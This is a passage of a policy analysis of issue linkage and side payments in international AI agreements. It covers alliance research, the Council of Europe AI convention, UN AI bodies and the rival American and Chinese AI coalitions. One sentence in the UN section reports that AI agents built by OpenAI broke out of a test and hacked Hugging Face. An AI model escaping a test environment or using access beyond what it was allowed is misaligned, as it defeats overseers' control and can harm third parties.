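The model so far treats each government as a single decision-maker, but a linked benefit also creates groups within the country that want to keep it. If a country receives chips for accepting training limits, its data-centre companies and universities have a reason to lobby against breaking the limits, even after the government that signed the treaty has left office.

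A linked deal can also bring in supporters at the start. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, where farmers usually resist opening the market. She argues that adding other subjects to the deal brings in groups that care about them, and that formal negotiating rules help by making the link believable.

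More recent work suggests that these groups also need a way to check whether promises made to them are kept. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* tracks the positions of 32 American environmental groups on trade deals with environmental clauses from 2002 to 2023. Groups with more ties to intergovernmental environmental organisations were more likely to support the deals, even after Lee allowed for their revenue, their access to politicians and the design of each agreement. Through these ties, the groups learned about violations and gained allies who could press for action. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had ties of this kind on illegal logging, tended to support linkage, while the Sierra Club, which had fewer ties, opposed it. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth were reluctant to endorse the American trade agreement with Peru, although the Bush administration had promised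 to include seven environmental treaties in future trade deals.

Groups that already favour compromise may be more likely to build ties with international bodies, so the ties may not have changed their position. The finding still matters for AI because few outside groups could tell whether a foreign laboratory was keeping to a training limit.

Domestic groups can also weaken enforcement. A buyer's data-centre companies would lobby their government to keep its promises, but the seller's chip companies would lobby theirs to keep selling after a violation. If the chip companies are stronger, the buyer can cheat without losing the chips.

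Supporters also protect a deal only while they have influence. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, a study of alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001, found that non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early after a change in the groups that kept the government in power. Such changes made no difference in democracies.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

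Most treaty research covers only talks that succeeded, so it cannot show whether linkage helped them succeed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, used diplomatic histories to find alliance talks that failed as well. The data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 that involved at least one European power, and 127 of them ended without an alliance.

The linked subject was economic, usually a promise of trade. In 1946, for example, Britain and Jordan signed a defence treaty in which each promised to treat the other's commerce no worse than that of its most favoured trading partner. Governments often negotiate trade and defence separately, so putting them in one treaty is a choice.

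Poast matched negotiations in which a state offered trade concessions with similar ones in which none did, based on the size of the smallest army involved, whether the states were neighbours, how many states took part, and other factors. From 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points.

That figure may be too high, because historians have less reason to record a trade offer when the talks failed. After allowing for such missing offers, Poast estimated the effect at 23 points at most. From 1815 to 1859, trade offers seemed to reduce the chance of agreement by 51 points. He had expected no benefit in those years, because European governments did not widely accept free-trade deals until Britain and France signed one in 1860.

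Both estimates rest on very few cases. Poast found only 12 trade offers and eight offers of aid between 1815 and 1945. The evidence for 1860 to 1945 suggests that trade offers probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The rarity of the offers also suggests that linkage is difficult. Governments may have to persuade voters who dislike the concession, and then make sure that officials carry it out.

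A second study, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013), examines whether allies kept their promises. It focuses on buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought or might soon fight, as Poland did between the world wars. Invaders often target buffer states, which makes other governments reluctant to defend them, so their alliances are a hard test of whether linkage makes commitments credible.

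Poast reports that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer attacks, invasions and occupations than those with other alliances or none, and that their allies broke the terms less often. Trade may have given the allies a reason to defend these states, but the allies may also have offered it to states they already meant to defend.

### Why states break alliances

The largest test covers 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, first sorted them by how they ended.

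| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length in years |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke its terms or left early | 105 | 8.8 |
| The members replaced its main obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| It reached its planned end | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence to an outsider | 33 | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or continued under a new treaty | 44 | – |

Alliances that one side broke had lasted longer, on average, than those that ended as planned, so length is a poor measure of reliability. Leeds and Savun instead estimated the yearly risk that an alliance would end in a violation, treating other endings as separate risks. The table gives the changes in that risk, some calculated here from their estimates.

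| Circumstance or feature | Change in yearly risk of violation |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by over 10% since signing | +154% |
| A member forms a new alliance with an outsider | +119% |
| A member's political system has changed markedly | +76% |
| The treaty includes cooperation on non-military subjects | −62% |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | −59% |
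| Democratic members | −55% |
| The treaty required formal ratification | No clear effect |

Suppose an alliance without linkage has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a violation each year. With linkage, a 62 per cent reduction would lower that chance to 1.9 per cent. Over ten years, the chance would be about 40 per cent without linkage and 17 per cent with it.

Multiplying these effects together shows how much change linkage can offset. After a shift in power, a linked alliance was about as likely to end in a violation as an unlinked alliance with no such shift. If a member's political system had also changed, the linked alliance was about 70 per cent more likely to end in a violation than an unlinked alliance with neither change.

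Linkage had no clear effect on whether allies renegotiated their main obligations. It reduced the yearly risk of an alliance ending early, through either violation or renegotiation, by about 32 per cent. Leeds and Savun also conclude in *Terminating Alliances* (2007) that linkage makes leaders less likely to abandon an alliance, even after allowing for changed circumstances.

Some other ways of strengthening an alliance did not work. Formal ratification made little difference to whether a treaty was violated. Treaties that required close military cooperation in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in a violation, perhaps because the members soon quarrelled over the details. For example, Syria and Libya agreed to merge their armed forces in 1980, and the plan quickly failed. The links that helped were to subjects outside the alliance, such as trade, territory or the rights of minorities.

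### Did linkage cause the difference?

Governments choose which treaties to link, and that choice could explain the results even if linkage has no effect. Suppose that half of 100 alliances are between friendly states, which break 10 per cent of their alliances, while other states break 40 per cent of theirs. Friendly states add trade clauses to 80 per cent of their alliances, and the others add them to 20 per cent. Even if the clauses have no effect, 16 per cent of the alliances with trade clauses would break, compared with 34 per cent of those without.

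| | Friendly states | Other states | Total | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trade clauses | 40 | 10 | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Without trade clauses | 10 | 40 | 50 | 17 (34%) |

The linked alliances break less than half as often as the unlinked ones, but only because friendly states added the clauses. Researchers can correct for this only if they can measure how friendly the states were.

Leeds and Savun acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effect of a treaty's design from the circumstances that led states to choose it. Kelley's study of the criminal court avoided some of this difficulty because the United States made its request after governments had joined. No similar event forced some alliances to add trade clauses and others to leave them out.

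The bias could also run the other way, because a government that distrusts its ally has more reason to ask for a trade clause as insurance. If most links arose this way, the linked alliances would have been riskier from the start, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one. Poast's focus on buffer states partly guards against the first problem, since no ally would choose them as an easy partner, but it doesn't explain why some buffer states got trade clauses and others did not.

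Friendliness between governments probably explains part of the 62 per cent, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because Leeds and Savun controlled for democracy, differences in power and later changes in both countries. Those controls still miss much of what makes two governments trust each other.

### From alliances to AI agreements

Poast argues that if linkage works for states at risk of invasion, it should work in nearly any setting. That is true only if other treaties pose an easier version of the same problem, and AI agreements differ in ways that matter in the model.

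If an enemy attacks and an ally stays away, everyone can usually see it, although alliance treaties often leave governments room to argue about what they promised. Poast and Dancy (2026) point out that vague treaty language lets members keep their freedom in a crisis. A secret AI training run, by contrast, could stay hidden for years. In the example, suppose a government can cheat on the AI accord for two years before its partner finds out. It gains 18 in total, 10 in the first year and a discounted 8 in the second. The future gains it loses start a year later and are worth only 12.8, so the linked pair that held before now fails.

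The temptation to cheat is also different. Allies must meet their most demanding obligation only if war comes, while companies under a training limit must hold back every day. If a government believed that a short period of cheating would give it a permanent lead, it might not expect its partner to be able to punish it afterwards, and no realistic trade benefit would then be enough to deter it.

AI treaties may need linkage more than alliances do, however. If one ally cheats, the other can withdraw its protection without exposing anyone else. Members of an AI treaty who punished a cheat by dropping their own limits would raise the risk for everybody, including states that had complied. Cutting off access to chips or markets would mainly hurt the cheat, as the ozone treaty's trade limits did. Leeds and Savun studied only alliances between two states, so their work provides little evidence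 about punishment by a large group.

The linked benefit must also be something the other side wants. Poast's comparison of the years before and after 1860 suggests that the same offer can help in one period and hurt in another. Advanced chips are valuable now, but a buyer that learns to make its own would have less reason to keep an AI accord linked to chip sales. Similarly, in the example, a fall in the trade gain from 2 to 1.4 was enough to break the pair.

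## Concessions and capacity-building in the first AI treaty and the UN's AI bodies

No AI agreement yet offers its members a benefit as concrete as the trade clauses in some alliance treaties. Governments have used smaller inducements. Negotiators at the Council of Europe weakened their AI convention so that the states with the biggest AI companies would sign it. Supporters of AI resolutions at the United Nations have promised poorer states training, money and computing power.

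### The dispute over private companies

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2022 to write a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union joined the talks, as did 11 observer states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan.

The main dispute was over how the treaty should treat private companies, which build most AI systems and use them to decide things like who gets a loan or a job interview. The United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a state opted its companies in. The EU wanted it to cover companies too unless a state opted them out. Either rule would have let a government exempt its companies, but under the EU's it would have had to announce the exemption.

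Talks stalled in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Four of the five were only observers, but the threat was serious because a treaty without the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would have been worth much less.

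### What each state may choose

The Council's ministers adopted a compromise that May. Under Article 3 of the text (Council of Europe, 2024), members must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a member has a looser duty to "address risks and impacts". It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

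Suppose a welfare office and a private bank both use AI to assess applicants. The welfare office must follow the convention's rules on transparency and on responsibility for harm in any member country. The bank must follow them only if its government has chosen to apply them to companies. Otherwise the government can address the bank's use of AI in another way, and the Council of Europe accepts in its explanatory report that voluntary measures may be enough.

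The drafters expected governments that took the looser option to develop their approach over time. But members can change their declarations whenever they like, so a government could also move from the stricter option to the looser one. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

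The convention has other gaps that matter more for the most powerful systems. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on unreleased systems, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could probably train an extremely powerful system and keep it in its laboratory without breaching the convention, even in a country that had chosen the stricter option.

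### What the compromise bought

The convention had 21 signatories by October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026.

| | Eligible from the start | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, for its 27 members | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other Council of Europe members | 19 | 15 | 0 |
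| Observer states in the talks | 11 | 5 | 0 |

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are needed, and because the EU is not a Council member, at least three of them must come from members.

The compromise probably changed who signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. All five had threatened to stay out. None of them has ratified the convention or declared how it would treat private companies, though the declaration is not due until a state ratifies.

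President Joe Biden's administration signed the treaty in autumn 2024, but the signature lost most of its value within months because President Donald Trump, who took over in January 2025, opposes international control of AI. American ratification looks unlikely for now. Britain, Canada and Japan may still ratify, and two years is not especially slow for a treaty of this kind.

A weakened clause is an awkward side payment because the other states grant it before they know whether the recipient will join. The looser option will stay in the text even if the United States never ratifies, and governments that never asked for it can use it. Ukraine did so in 2025, when it declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" on private companies.

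The harm is limited, though, because the compromise still let parties choose the stricter option. Norway applied the convention's principles and obligations to private companies when it signed. The EU declared that it would apply them through its AI Act, a 2024 law that already covers companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. The EU, the only party to have ratified, has therefore promised roughly what its own law already required. In the terms of Kelley's study of the criminal court, the convention has so far screened its members much more than constrained them.

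### The resolutions of 2024 and 2025

The United States and China competed for support in the UN General Assembly, where each needed the votes of developing countries. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which more than 120 states co-sponsored, including China. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means help with skills, computing power, data and institutions so that poorer states can use and govern the technology. More than 140 states co-sponsored that resolution, including the United States.

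Neither resolution is binding, both leave out military AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. China's text called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which reads like a complaint about American limits on chip exports, but the United States could accept it because it created no duty to sell anything. The two governments' support for each other's texts resembles vote trading, but it may have been only courtesy, since adding its name to a non-binding text commits a government to very little.

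In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the UN General Assembly's members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. They also asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance capacity-building. The Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, again by consensus. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion and cannot make rules.

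Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, the coalition of developing countries, and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks on the UN's AI bodies but had not given up its main priorities, notably capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU cared most about the panel's scientific independence. Its spokesman argued that the two bodies would themselves build capacity by spreading knowledge. That kind of help is much cheaper than what the group had in mind.

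### The vote on the panel in February 2026

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members did not vote.

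The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, though the panel cannot regulate anything. Her point about competence has some merit, since the UN has little technical expertise of its own, but that is also a reason to appoint 40 outside experts.

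Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing a possible conflict of interest over links to a state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay, whose government is close to Washington.

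Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, so even close American allies did not share Washington's objection. Supporting the panel committed them to little because it only writes assessments, so the vote is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a resolution calling for limits on their own laboratories.

The panel has survived American opposition so far. Its members' terms run until February 2029, and in September 2026 it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The American position did not soften, and Trump told the Assembly that the United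 States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### What poorer states ask for

Before the first Global Dialogue, UN officials consulted governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is roughly what one would expect, since most UN members are developing countries. It suggests that a treaty about safety alone would offer many governments something they consider less urgent.

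The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, said views were converging on four subjects: the promise of AI for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. They wrote that countries need capacity as well as access, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

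There was less agreement on human rights than this suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, points out that the Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Nor did the statements of Turkey and Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. It argues that access to AI technology is the one recurring theme that could produce actual commitments.

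The most detailed list of demands in Geneva came from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it asked governments to:

- set up a global fund for AI;
- make technology transfer mandatory;
- treat the data used to train AI as a resource that belongs to the country it comes from;
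- promote open-source AI;
- give developing countries a real part in setting safety standards.

It wanted "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" instead of declarations. Mandatory technology transfer will be the hardest of these to win, as it was in the ozone talks.

### What governments have funded and what they have promised

In July 2025, Guterres answered the request for financing options in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire a national strategy and a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

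Others had already announced large funding plans, including a $60 billion fund for Africa. Guterres warned that several had no identified source of money. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might still get nothing.

Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN Geneva (2026). In July he was still about to present recommendations for it, nearly two years after a UN advisory body had proposed it, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. In November a summit in Barbados ended with another appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

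| Request | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training and policy advice | UN agencies, development banks and some donors already provide it |
| A network of training and exchange centres | More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres |
| A Global Fund for AI | Guterres has set a $3 billion target |
| Shared regional pools of AI chips | Participants proposed them at the Barbados summit |
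| Mandatory technology transfer | A demand, with no agreement |

Training is the cheapest item and the furthest along. Guterres's report cites a German course for officials and claims that 87 per cent of graduates have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. That figure is hard to take at face value, since no graduate implements a national strategy alone, but a donor can repeat such a course at little cost.

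The fund would be small for what its supporters expect of it. The UN classes 92 members as vulnerable, and an even split of $3 billion would give each about $33 million. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that would buy about 800 advanced chips, while the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands.

Some proposed ways of raising and spending money would suit a treaty better than ordinary aid would. Guterres suggested that creditors could cancel a poor country's debts if it spent an equivalent sum on AI. He also pointed to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Paying by results lets donors withhold money if a country misses its targets, as they could when they paid Russia in stages to close its CFC plants.

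The targets in Guterres's plan are for building AI capacity, such as training specialists or setting up computing centres. A recipient would not have to sign anything, or limit or report any training run, so the funds would not strictly be side payments. Supporters of a treaty could attach such conditions later, but poorer states would resist because they regard capacity-building as already owed to them.

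### Which states a binding treaty would have to pay

A country with no large data centres gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit on the training of powerful systems, much as Russia gave up nothing by accepting its Kyoto target. Its signature matters mostly because companies might otherwise move there to escape the limit. An offer of inspectors and $33 million could well be enough to persuade it to sign.

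States that plan large data centres, such as India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, matter for what they will build later, as India and China did in the ozone talks. They want many advanced chips, and the treaty would limit how they could use them. Offering them chips in return for joining could therefore give them the means to break the treaty. Canada made this mistake with nuclear technology when it gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

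In 2025 Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues sorted proposals for sharing the benefits of AI into three groups: sharing resources such as computing power, giving access to AI systems, and passing on part of the profits. The risk varies widely within each group. The table compares forms of payment by whether they would help a state train a system above an agreed limit and whether the provider could take them back.

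| Benefit | Helps to train a system above the limit? | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and testing centres | Very little | Future funding only |
| A share of AI companies' profits | Only if the state buys chips with it | Future payments only |
| Use of a finished system over the internet | A little, by training a new system on its answers | Yes, at once |
| Rented computing power abroad | Yes, unless the provider checks its use | Yes, at once |
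| Chips | Yes, in large numbers | No, but it can stop new sales |
| A copy of a finished system | Yes, as a head start | No |
| Work in a joint laboratory that trains powerful systems | Yes, through know-how | No |

The safest benefits to offer are those a provider can withdraw, but these are also the least attractive to recipients. A government that depends on a foreign company for AI can lose access in a dispute, and the South Centre objects to this kind of dependence. It prefers open-source AI, which would give states copies that no provider could withdraw. This would make states more independent but enforcement harder. A treaty could allow open copies of systems well below its limit and offer more powerful ones only over the internet.

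Regional pools of chips are a reasonable compromise. A single pool funded with the whole $3 billion would have about 75,000 chips at the assumed price, nearly as many as the largest training clusters of 2024, so it would need supervision. But one pool is easier to inspect than 92 small centres, and its operator could refuse a forbidden training run.

Help with oversight has the fewest drawbacks. Testing centres, registers of data centres and trained inspectors add almost nothing to a state's ability to train large systems and make its compliance easier to check. They are also the nearest equivalent to what the ozone fund pays for, which is the extra cost of complying. The South Centre asked in Geneva for help to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", so there is demand for this kind of help, though probably less than for chips.

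### Certification with trade limits

In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting agreed AI standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other specialised equipment.

A ban on importing goods made with uncertified AI systems would be difficult to enforce. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot see whether the designer of a car part used such a system. The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

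Limits on chip exports are more practical because only a few economies, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. These economies could start the scheme without waiting for many others to join. China's chip industry weakens the scheme by offering another source of chips.

A certificate would also let a state buy the equipment the treaty is supposed to control. This is tolerable if inspectors can detect a large training run and suppliers will then stop selling. Without reliable inspection, certified states would be the best placed to cheat.

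### Joint laboratories

Also in 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues described an international partnership that would develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries without their own. They recognised that this could spread dangerous technology. Staff who help to train a powerful system learn how to do it, and they keep that knowledge if their government leaves the treaty.

They also described a joint project for safety research, which is a more promising inducement. Its researchers would need access to advanced systems and substantial computing power, so they would learn something about building such systems, though mostly about testing and controlling them. A government might value places on the project for its scientists, but probably not enough to give up a planned AI industry.

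### Payments from the follower to the leader

In all of these schemes, the leading states pay the others. A state that is behind in AI may also have reason to pay the leader if the treaty would let it catch up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader expects a benefit of 6 if the race continues and the follower expects 1. A treaty that caps the power of new systems would give the leader 5 and the follower 4, because the leader would have to wait at the cap while the follower reached it. The leader refuses, although the treaty would raise their combined benefit from 7 to 9. If the follower offers a concession worth 2, such as better access to its market, the leader gets 7 and the follower 2, and both prefer the treaty. Any concession worth between 1 and 3 would work.

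Which state pays depends on the treaty's terms. If the treaty froze both states where they stood, the leader would keep its advantage and the follower would want compensation. Governments may also disagree about who is ahead, and a leader that expects a decisive advantage from racing might put its own figure far above 6, and then the follower could not afford the price.

A payment of this kind need not give anyone the capability that the treaty restrains, since the leader already has it. As with other side payments, yearly instalments would be safer than a lump sum. The payments should shrink over time, because once the two states are level, each might expect 3.5 from racing and 4.5 from the treaty, and neither would need paying to stay. They would have to keep the leader in the treaty during the early years, while it still had a lead to lose.

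## The rival American and Chinese AI coalitions

The United States and China both offer other governments benefits for joining their AI coalitions, though neither asks members to limit the training of powerful systems. The American coalition, Pax Silica, is a framework on AI supply chains. China proposed a rival coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty a year later. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. In the summer of 2026, American officials drafted a letter telling their partners to choose between the two.

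### What Pax Silica asks and offers

The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, but the United States wants its signatories to take part in joint projects and export controls so that they depend less on adversaries for minerals, models and chips. In return, they get access to shared investment opportunities in AI-related projects, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Japan, South Korea and Australia have joined. The declaration had 25 signatories by October 2026, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

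Tying investment to supply chains is a substantive link, because a mine or chip factory that receives the money can also supply the coalition. It is harder to persuade countries to accept export controls. A country that makes chip equipment may lose Chinese customers by following American rules, and an investment opportunity is an uncertain reward, since no government knows when it signs whether anyone will invest.

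In June 2026, 35 governments signed the looser AI Opportunity Statement, agreeing on a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with the United States. Pax Silica has only 25 signatories, so at least ten of these governments have not joined it. Signing the statement required almost nothing of them, and they received no specific promises in return.

### What WAICO's founders signed

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work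 together and supporting open-source AI.

The ministry's summary of the treaty mentions no dues, voting rules or specific duties for members. Neither do two reports by Xinhua, China's state news agency: *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Joining therefore seems to require little of members. The work on standards could matter more later, because members that adopted the same technical standards as China would find it easier to buy from Chinese companies and harder to switch to others.

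The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania, Dominica and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

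China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. He said China would keep working to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, but he gave no budget. So most founders had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, and the organisation was not yet operating.

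| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Signatories in late 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| Ratification | Not needed | China was the first, in November 2026 |
| Main offer | Shared investment projects | Capacity-building and wider access to AI |
| Main request | Alignment on supply chains and export controls | Cooperation on standards, with no known specific duties |

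Many of the founders, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, already had poor relations with Washington, so China probably did not have to offer them much. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam are better evidence of WAICO's appeal because they also have close economic ties with the United States. Even so, a government could have joined simply to have a seat in case the organisation became important.

One of China's main attractions as a coalition partner is the open-weight AI it promotes, though governments can use these models without joining WAICO because anyone can download their trained parameters. But Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models. If it imposed them and exempted WAICO members, it could offer access as a side payment for joining.

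### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister responsible for AI, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai about three weeks later.

Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum. A company there plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and expects this to make Kazakhstan the world's second-largest producer. China holds so much of the gallium market that even this small amount could rank second. China has already used its control of critical minerals to retaliate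 in its tariff war with the United States.

In return, Kazakhstan needs American chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The plan is to spend $10 billion and install 100,000 advanced chips. That is more chips than the UN's proposed AI fund could buy for all the countries it is supposed to help.

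The Firebird agreements and Kazakhstan's signature of Pax Silica came in the same month, which suggests they were linked. But Kazakhstan was buying Nvidia chips before Pax Silica existed, and neither government has published a promise of chip licences in return for joining. Washington could also withhold licences if Kazakhstan left Pax Silica, though this leverage will shrink as the chips arrive.

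Chinese companies supply parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI industry, though RUSI found the full extent harder to establish. China also borders Kazakhstan and is one of its largest trading partners. Staying out of WAICO to please Washington would have risked offending Beijing, which Kazakhstan has to deal with regardless of what happens in AI.

Kazakhstan's leaders also had their own reasons for joining both groups. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. It calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning it seeks useful relations with competing powers instead of an exclusive alliance with one. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Membership in both groups gives Kazakhstan some say in any rules either one makes.

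China also offered Tokayev prestige. He stood beside Xi Jinping in the group photograph and spoke second at the opening, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. A host gives up almost nothing by granting such honours, but only one guest can speak second, so China cannot offer the same to all 38 founders.

### The draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft described the Pax Silica signature as a commitment, not "merely a membership subscription". It ruled out combining membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". It did not name China. An American official told Reuters the point was that "you can't have it both ways".

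The draft was undated, and the State Department would not comment on it. A week later, the department had still not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia. *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, published in September by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, reported that Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay in both coalitions. Kazakhstan was still in both on 22 October. By early December no government appeared to have confirmed receiving the letter, so the United States may never have sent it.

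Few governments answered in public. Thailand's foreign ministry said it had received no letter, Thai PBS World reported. Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said that the American demand had nothing to do with Thailand's tariff talks with Washington and that Thailand had felt no pressure. He also asked what "choose sides" meant and when a country would count as having done so. He had recently told a senior American defence official that joint military exercises were also separate from trade. A smaller country has good reason to insist on keeping such issues separate, because the United States can threaten Thailand over more issues than Thailand can threaten the United States over.

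China's embassy in Washington objected to the politicisation of trade and technology. The Kazakh embassy did not respond.

Pax Silica is supposed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, so American officials were reasonably concerned that a member with close ties to China could let some of it leak. But Kazakhstan had those ties before it joined, and leaving WAICO would not remove Chinese suppliers from its data centres. A real conflict would most likely arise over standards, if WAICO adopted some that were incompatible with American equipment.

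The demand for exclusivity also came late. China had publicly proposed WAICO almost a year before Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration, so Washington could have made exclusivity a condition of signing. Adding it afterwards changes a deal Kazakhstan had already accepted, and the declaration is not binding in any case.

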